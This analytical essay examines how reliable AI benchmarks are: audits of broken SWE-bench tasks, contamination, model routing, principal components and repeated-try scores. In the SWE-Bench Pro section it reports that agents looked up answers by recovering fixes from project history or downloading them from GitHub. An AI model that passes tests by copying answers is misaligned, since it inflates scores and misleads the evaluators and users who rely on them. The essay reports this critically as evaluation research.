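The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

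In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task was to make pyreverse, a diagram tool, show the type information in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

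The 82 tasks are about 16% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because the engineers did not examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those tasks are less likely to have tests that reject correct work, since o3 kept passing them, but their tests could easily be too lax. The 59.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark. Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

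If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to the system card Anthropic published two months after the audit. The model missed about 30 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82. OpenAI had called these tasks extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or human. Either the model could guess many of the unstated details from the project's conventions, or it remembered them.

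### Have the models seen the answers?

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks involves the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. The model mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1.

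OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 knew the original fix and had 15 turns to coax details out of each model, and a separate model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced material from some tasks:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given part of a task's title, named the right class and method and wrote out the original fix. The fix also deals with a missing password, which the hint didn't mention, so this was probably more than a good guess.
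- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, together with the four lines that the fix removed.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID, recited details of the description and the new code.

These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks and fixes. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks were affected, so we can't tell from the probes how many points the exposure added to the models' scores.

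Anthropic tried to measure this by having a model compare every patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. It then removed the tasks with suspicious patches for all models. At its reference setting, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on Verified, narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

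That seems right for most of the lead, with two reservations. First, when Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell but Mythos Preview's did not, which is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Second, the filter looks for copied code and comments, so it would probably miss a patch that passed because the model remembered one name.

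Contamination doesn't always inflate a score. CharXiv Reasoning is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, then altered 100 questions or their charts so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and its competitors from Google and OpenAI all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

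On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview correctly answered 24.0% of the questions with no web access and no separate reasoning step. Some of those answers came from deduction, so Anthropic takes the 15.1% accuracy of the short replies as a better upper bound on memorisation. For MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, Anthropic could not write comparable variants of most questions and left the score out of the system card.

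### SWE-Bench Pro and the puzzle of 80%

In February OpenAI stopped reporting Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Pro's public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and people wrote extra requirements for each task so that models would have less to guess. OpenAI's probes found fewer signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

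The best score on Pro also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task independently of the agents, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI summarised the results as about 30% of the benchmark being broken, and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

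It sorted the faults into four kinds. Three can make correct work fail: tests that are too strict, task descriptions that leave out requirements nobody could reasonably infer, and descriptions that are misleading or contradict the tests. The fourth, tests that check too little, lets incomplete work pass.

A model can score 80.3% on a test with 30% broken tasks because some of the broken tasks still accept some patches. The score corresponds to 587 passes and 144 failures.

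| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with tests that check too little | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least | 56 | 105 |

Lax tests account for a good part of the last row, but not all of it. Even if the model passed every task with lax tests, it must also have passed 26 broken tasks of other kinds by the first count, or 36 by the second. A broken task can still be passable, because a patch will pass a strict test if it happens to match the original programmer's choices.

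Agents had also found ways to look up the answers. CAIS found that they could recover fixes from the project's stored history or download them, and it blocked both routes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because models copied solutions from the history. Scale AI later reported that a frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, which lowered its score on the full test by nearly 16 points. It is unclear how much copying, if any, contributed to the 80.3%.

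OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because its models compete on these tests. In Anthropic's April table, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. But OpenAI also published the case against Verified, a test it had helped to make. As with Verified, reviewers closely examined only a selected group of tasks, so the 445 tasks that the filter passed may contain further faults.

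### How often do the tests reject good work and accept bad?

Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also tried to measure both kinds of error, by having a language model judge patches for 30 random tasks from Pro. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, even a model whose patches were all correct would score 76%, less than the 80.3% OpenAI cites. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and the strongest models may be better at guessing what a strict test requires.

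For DeepSWE itself, Datacurve reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. *TestJack* (2026), which audits runs that a benchmark has passed, rejected 43.5% of them on DeepSWE. The measures differ, since one is a share of wrong patches and the other a share of passing runs, but the results are hard to reconcile unless the auditors had different ideas of a correct solution. *TestJack* also rejected 7.6% of passing runs on Verified, which lowers the pass rate from 80.5% to 74.4%, and 29.2% on Pro, which lowers it from 51.4% to 36.4%.

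The most detailed study of strict tests, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), gave two language models the description and hidden tests of every task in Verified and in the public part of Pro. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every reasonable correct fix that a competent developer could write from the description alone. The study flagged a task as too strict if both models judged that the tests would reject some of these fixes. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public Pro tasks, though its rate of false alarms on Pro is unknown.

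These figures are higher than Epoch AI's early estimate partly because the standard is tougher. A task counts as too strict if its tests would reject at least one reasonable fix, even if most developers would write one that passes.

The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks could be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. But looser tests also let bad patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the re-grading is not a fully independent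 check.

By their numbers, a top-30 submission failed about 127 of the 500 tasks in Verified, and about 44 of those failures became passes under the looser tests. Strict tests therefore account for at most about a third of the failures. If all of those patches counted as correct, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, some by as many as ten places.

Lax tests push scores the other way, perhaps by more. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a project called SWE-ABS that wrote stronger tests for Verified. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had originally passed, or about 73 tasks for each of 30 submissions. *TestJack*'s lower rate comes to about 30 tasks. The stronger tests had problems of their own, since the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because they demanded details of the original fix. (Passing is also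 a lower bar than acceptance: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.)

Scores on Verified may therefore be too high overall, even though many failures are unfair. These opposing errors partly cancel out in a model's total, but they affect different tasks for different models, so the ranking near the top remains unreliable.

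Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, replied to OpenAI on Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9% but any model below that score could still improve. This is a fair defence of using the test on weaker models. Among the top 30 submissions, though, nearly two-thirds of the failures were on tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, so much of the remaining improvement would come from guessing details the tasks don't state.

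Benchmarks other than SWE-bench also have grading faults. *Veritas* (2026) confirmed this by running test solutions through their graders. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its grader, and on 72 of 500 tasks the verdict changed when the model graded the same answer again. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a lower rate, with confirmed faults in 6 of 66 tasks. Critics have also disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

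### What happens after repair

In October 2026, Pro's makers published their own repair, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspicious tasks. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, so 66% of the benchmark changed. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, for instance to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests and exhausting its memory.

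The most common fault in the tasks themselves, found in 141 of them, was that the tests enforced a requirement missing from the instructions. The engineers generally added the requirement to the instructions and left the hidden tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. In one task, a program had to list an application as "Sample", but models following the instructions wrote "Sample.app". No model had solved this task before the repair. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems in a follow-up test solved it, which is strong evidence that the earlier failures were due to a fault in the test.

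On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9%. Most of the best models' failures have disappeared, partly because the faults are gone and partly because clearer instructions leave less to work out. The repair may also have favoured some models. The team looked for faulty tasks by studying the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was less likely to notice a test that was unfair only to other models.

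Dan and colleagues write of the strongest systems that "small differences among them are not capability differences". That is clearly true of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which failed four and six tasks. Opus 5 and Astra are 16 tasks apart, or about 3.3 standard errors, which is too much to put down to chance. But Opus 5 ran at a higher effort setting and with different tools, so the setup may explain the gap. The new version also blocks internet access during the test, so a model can't download a fix, but it could still remember one because the original fixes were public before these models were trained. Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a remaining limitation. Clearer instructions and better grading can't remove it, which is one reason OpenAI now favours privately written tests.

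## Why can models with nearly equal totals have different strengths?

On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 failed six, but these totals don't show whether they failed the same tasks.

Two models that each solve 90 of 100 items may miss the same items or different ones. If both miss the same ten, access to the second model adds nothing on this test. If they have no misses in common, a person who always picked the right model for each item would solve all 100. If their errors are unrelated, each model misses about a tenth of the items the other misses, so they share about one error and that person would solve about 99.

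Two models can make different errors without having different strengths. Suppose half of a test's questions are about law and half are about physics. If one model's ten errors are all in law and the other's are all in physics, a user knows which model to ask about each subject. If both models' errors are scattered across both subjects, the models disagree on particular questions, but a user can't tell in advance which one will be right.

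### How far the errors overlap

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on every item of 16 benchmarks. They then calculated the score from always using the model most likely to get each item right. On GPQA Diamond, the best single model scored 94.0%, and choosing the best model for each item would have scored 99.0%. The same method raised the score from 70.5% to 86.4% on a test of medical calculations and from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

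On average, the ideal choice removed 54% of the best model's errors. This average weights all benchmarks equally, however few errors the best model made on them. The mean score rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, a 36% cut in errors. The 82% in the paper's subtitle ("Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance") assumes ten attempts by every model and a free judge that always recognises a correct answer. Most of the team work at Martian, a company whose business is choosing among models for each question, so they have an interest in large gains.

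Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates the gain. If 21 models each had a 50% chance of solving an item and tried it ten times, the luckiest would solve it about eight times. Fowler and colleagues estimate how this excess would shrink with more attempts and subtract it. The correction is small, lowering the result from 89.4% to 88.8% on average.

Repeating a question doesn't remove all luck. If a model picks C on every attempt at a four-option question for a bad reason, it still gets full credit when C is right. If four models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 68% of the items. With 21 models, at least one would be right on over 99%. The ideal score counts an item as correct if any model gets it right, so an ideal score near 100% on a multiple-choice test is unsurprising.

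Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested whether guessing explains the gain from choosing the best model for each question by removing the answer options from 79 GPQA Diamond questions. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, so an ideal choice of model for each question would score 100%. Without them, every model failed the same ten questions, and the ideal score fell to 87%. The best single model's score also fell, from 91% to 77%. The ideal choice beat the best single model by about 9 points with the options and 10 without, so guessing can't explain most of the gain on these questions.

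The gain always equals the share of items that the best model misses minus the share that every model misses. Chen measured both on three tests:

| Test | Models | Best single model | Ideal choice | Items that every model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

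Chen's prompts or grading probably caused many of the shared failures in the first row, which counts the 17 MATH-500 problems that none of Chen's models solved. In the leaderboard scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the best model missed only four of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 13 of those 17.

A fault in the answer key can also make every model fail. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one right option. Such cases were rare, though, and most of the 160 questions had a correct key.

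Models also share real mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models miss the same multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. The agreement is stronger between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Chen's newer models show a similar pattern. On a mix of older tests, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families.

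These correlations don't show how often a whole group of models fails together. For example, three models could each miss half of the items, with no correlation between any two. All three might miss the same quarter of the items, with exactly one model missing each of the others. Their scores and pairwise correlations would be the same if all three answered a quarter of the items correctly and exactly two missed each of the others, even though the three would then never fail on the same item.

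### Can anyone predict which model will be right?

A router is a program that reads a question and chooses a model to answer it. If models had clear specialities, a good router should get close to the ideal choice. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of that ideal. On the one benchmark checked for run-to-run luck, 93% of the gap remained when a model counted as correct only if most of its ten answers to a question were right.

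The routers mainly learned which models were best overall and did badly on questions that only a few models could solve. On one benchmark with nine models, questions that at most three models solved made up 14% of the questions but accounted for 65% of the gap. Using ten times as much training data and larger, better-tuned routers raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

Chen's results are similar. The best of 15 models scored 90.1% on held-out questions, and a router trained to choose among them scored 90.6%. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of every model's strengths and asked it to choose a model for each question, it always chose the best one overall.

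Models make different errors, but it is hard to tell from the text of a question which model will answer it correctly. Large gains from choosing the best model for each question are poor evidence that one model specializes in physics and another in law. A difference that holds across many questions of the same kind would be better evidence.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Averaging over a whole benchmark cancels much of the scatter in individual errors, and the averages agree fairly well. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the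 analysis swap the last two figures and count 15 benchmarks.)

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 and their scores follow a bell curve, they rank a random pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. For two models of nearly equal overall ability, the figure is closer to 50%.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a general ability, which counts equally on both, and a specific strength that matters only on that benchmark. If general ability has standard deviation *g* across the models and each specific strength has standard deviation *s*, the correlation between the benchmarks is

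*g*²/(*g*² + *s*²)

In a sample of models released from 2019 to 2026, *g* might be three times as large as *s*, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models released within a few months of each other, *g* might be only as large as *s*, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The specific strengths are equally large in both samples, but they are much easier to overlook in the first.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Coverage is also sparse, so some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine.

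Two benchmarks can be highly correlated across many models even when the top models differ widely on one of them. In Amin's panel of 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond have a correlation of 0.72. Yet the top five coding models were 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. These two spreads seem to come from slightly different sets of five. The 1.3-point spread appears to include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 74.1% on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% and 94.3%, so the same five models may be about 20 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

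Different settings could explain part of such a gap. Amin took most of the scores from developers' own reports, which don't all use the same settings. Moving GPT-5.4 from its standard effort setting to the highest, without changing its weights, raised its GPQA Diamond score by 7.8 points relative to the level its coding score predicts.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis is a way to look for patterns across many benchmarks. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns with the greatest variance across models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance.) The second component is the weighted sum with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's share of the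 total variance measures how much of the difference between models it captures.

When two benchmarks are on a common scale and have a positive correlation *r*, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and reflects how good a model is overall. It accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance. The second component is proportional to the difference between the scores, which shows which test the model does better on, and accounts for the remaining (1 − *r*)/2. For *r* = 0.73, the shares are 86.5% and 13.5%.

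Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half of the variance. It is close to a plain average of the benchmarks because its main weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

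Epoch AI compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape to see which were more than noise. Only the second stood out, and it was borderline. It has positive weights on tests of working with a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Its negative weights are on tests of video and images (−0.35 and −0.28) and on the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). A model with a high score on this component is better at agentic work than its overall level suggests, and worse at vision and difficult mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

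The table had many gaps, and Epoch AI filled each one with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This may make a model look more like its neighbours than it is. It could strengthen the general component, and also the second component if a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models.

The first component's share of the variance varies widely with the sample. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four models released from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length arrived. The drop at best suggests that models are becoming more specialised, because four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have well over a third of the variance even if the scores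 were unrelated.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Examiners who need to compare students on different exams use item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The number *a* is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which *a* is 1 for every item. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, a second to 88%, a third to 95% and a fourth to 98%. An item therefore separates models best when their ability is close to its difficulty.

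The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this kind of S-curve to whole benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI estimated all of these together for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Models tested on two benchmarks show how the difficulty of the two compares. If the same models score 80% on one and 30% on the other, the second is harder, and Epoch AI can then compare a model tested only on the first with one tested only on the second.

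Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete.

If a single capability determined performance on every benchmark, two models with the same index would have the same expected score on each one. Epoch AI acknowledges that this assumption is too simple. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model might have 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

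The limits of a single ability scale are clearest when comparing people with AI systems. Most people do well on the puzzles of ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't account for both results, because the more able test-taker would be expected to do better on both tests.

The usual solution is to give each model several abilities and each item a weight for every one of them, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes. With two abilities, the formula can be written as

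*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*k*₁*θ*₁ + *k*₂*θ*₂ − *b*)))

Suppose one model has abilities of 2 in coding and 1 in science, and another has the reverse. On an item with difficulty 1 that weights both abilities at one half, each model has a 62% chance of answering correctly. On a pure coding item of the same difficulty, the first has a 73% chance and the second 50%. A balanced test would show a tie, even though each model would be clearly better for some users.

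Analysts have modeled benchmark scores using four abilities, which correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. But most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, so many combinations of abilities and weights fit the scores about equally well. Repeated fits produced the same four abilities only after the analysts added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. The division also depends on the level of detail. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* reports evidence for two distinct abilities within planning alone.

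### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the capabilities index and GPT-6 Astra at 169. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a human professional. In Anthropic's release table for Fable 5.2, Fable succeeded on 41.3% of these projects and Astra on about 21%.

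A 5-point lead on the index might account for some of that difference, since scores can rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Results from the summer allow a rough check. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported index values of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the July update of the Remote Labor Index gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% and GPT-5.5 a score of 6.3%. An S-curve through the two Fable models predicts what the OpenAI models would score if the capabilities index were all that mattered:

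| Model | Capabilities index | Remote Labor Index | Prediction from the Fable curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 16.1% | Used to fit the curve |
| GPT-5.5 | 160 (Pro version) | 6.3% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | Used to fit the curve |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | About 21% | 30% |

On this estimate, Fable 5.2's higher index accounts for about 11 of the 20 points between it and Astra. The other 9 could reflect a specific strength in this kind of work. GPT-5.5 scores below the curve by a similar amount, which makes a chance result less likely.

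The estimate is rough, because the curve is based on only two points and GPT-5.5 may rank below its Pro version on the index. Anthropic published the November comparison, and differences in harness could have favoured its own model. Not all Claude models have this strength, since Anthropic's table puts Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%.

The capabilities index also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

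### One ability or many?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

The early history of language models supports the deep reading. Models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks without being trained for each one. Benchmarks in different categories also correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks in the same category. This is also consistent with the deep reading, but a developer that spends more on everything would produce the same correlations.

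Claudiness, the second component, is some evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also pay heavily for specialised training data, which would make less sense if one ability were enough. Epoch AI considers neither point decisive, because Claudiness is barely distinguishable from noise and training on specialised data might improve other skills too.

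Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor may largely reflect model size. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so the effect of size can look like an ability if an analysis leaves size out. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. When it was fitted to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, there was no longer one dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an alternative based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This weakens the case for reading the first component as a single ability but doesn't refute it, because greater size could raise one ability that all tasks share.

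More correlations between well-known benchmarks won't settle the question, because developers can train for them. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not been trained on and checking whether the results follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. There is also a selection effect, since a benchmark attracts more attention if the best models do badly on it.

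A complete table of scores would also help, covering several dozen models released within a few months of each other and each tested several times on the same items with the same harness. That would remove the gaps and the wide date range, and show whether particular models' strengths persist on new items of the same kind.

A developer could test this further by training copies of one model on extra material from a single field, such as coding, and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks. Higher scores in chemistry and video editing as well as coding would support the deep reading. If only coding improved, a higher coding score would give users little reason to expect better answers in chemistry.

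## What do users notice that test scores leave out?

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 regular users of AI tools for *From Feelings to Metrics*, and 86% said a model had at some point felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The team recruited them on social media, and nearly half were AI specialists, so the share among ordinary users could be quite different. Of the respondents, 82% had tested models informally, which users call vibe-testing, usually by giving them tasks from their own work and comparing the answers side by side. When judging an answer, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well it fitted their way of working. A typical benchmark measures only correctness, often on a single attempt.

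### Getting simple things right every time

A model that answers 97% of simple questions correctly can be less dependable than it sounds. If its errors are unrelated, someone who asks it four such questions gets four right answers only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴).

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *Humanity's First Exam*. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind. The test has 544 prompts that people should find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change the names, wording or picture but need the same skill. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

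Every model answered every prompt six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, pass@1 is *c*/6. The other scores describe what happens when someone draws four of the six answers at random. With C(*a*, 4) for the number of ways to choose four things from *a*, they are

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. If a model gets a question right in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers exclude the wrong one.

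The family scores cover 16 answers, four to each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, which is the product of the prompts' pass^4 values.

| Model | One try (pass@1) | All four tries at a prompt (pass^4) | All 16 tries in a family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
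| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on one try, with an average of 96.9%. Their average falls to 95.5% when they must answer the same question correctly four times, and to 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires four correct answers to each of four versions of the question. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real models do much better because they mostly give the same verdict each time a prompt is repeated. A model that always solved 97% of the prompts and always failed the rest would complete about 0.97⁴ of the families, or 88.5%, however many times each prompt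 was repeated.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the top twelve score at least 99.3% on family pass@4. That measure is lenient, since a model that always solves one prompt in a family and always fails the other three gets full marks. GPT-6.2 Astra fails 11 prompts, about 2% of the total, on almost every try, so asking again would not help a user much with those. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues trace about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to prompts that a model failed on all six tries. The other half comes from prompts that it solved on some tries and failed on others.

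The strict score separates the models better. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on one try and by 11.9 points on family pass^4. The error bars grow by less than the lead does, so the lead rises from about 1.9 standard errors to 3.0. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 rises from 4.3 standard errors to 6.6.

Small differences in settings have a similar effect. Lowering GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort reduces its score on one try only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but reduces its family pass^4 from 92.4% to 74.3%. A customer using the low-effort setting may therefore find the model much less dependable than its leaderboard rank suggests.

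### Are people more reliable?

Four people tried to solve each original prompt without tools, and the team kept it only if at least three succeeded. On the prompts in the final test, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, below the pass@1 of each of the seven models in the table. If people did equally well on the variants and their errors were unrelated, they would get a whole family right on the first pass 68% of the time. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries, so the test doesn't show that models are less reliable than people.

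People and models make mistakes on different tasks. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning hardly helped with them. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low reduced its family pass^4 by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision.

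This may be why such failures stand out. Someone who sees a model solve a hard equation and then miscount the mugs in a photo will probably remember the mistake. The test exaggerates the contrast because the team kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd and at least one model had failed. Its error rates therefore don't measure how often a model makes such mistakes in everyday use.

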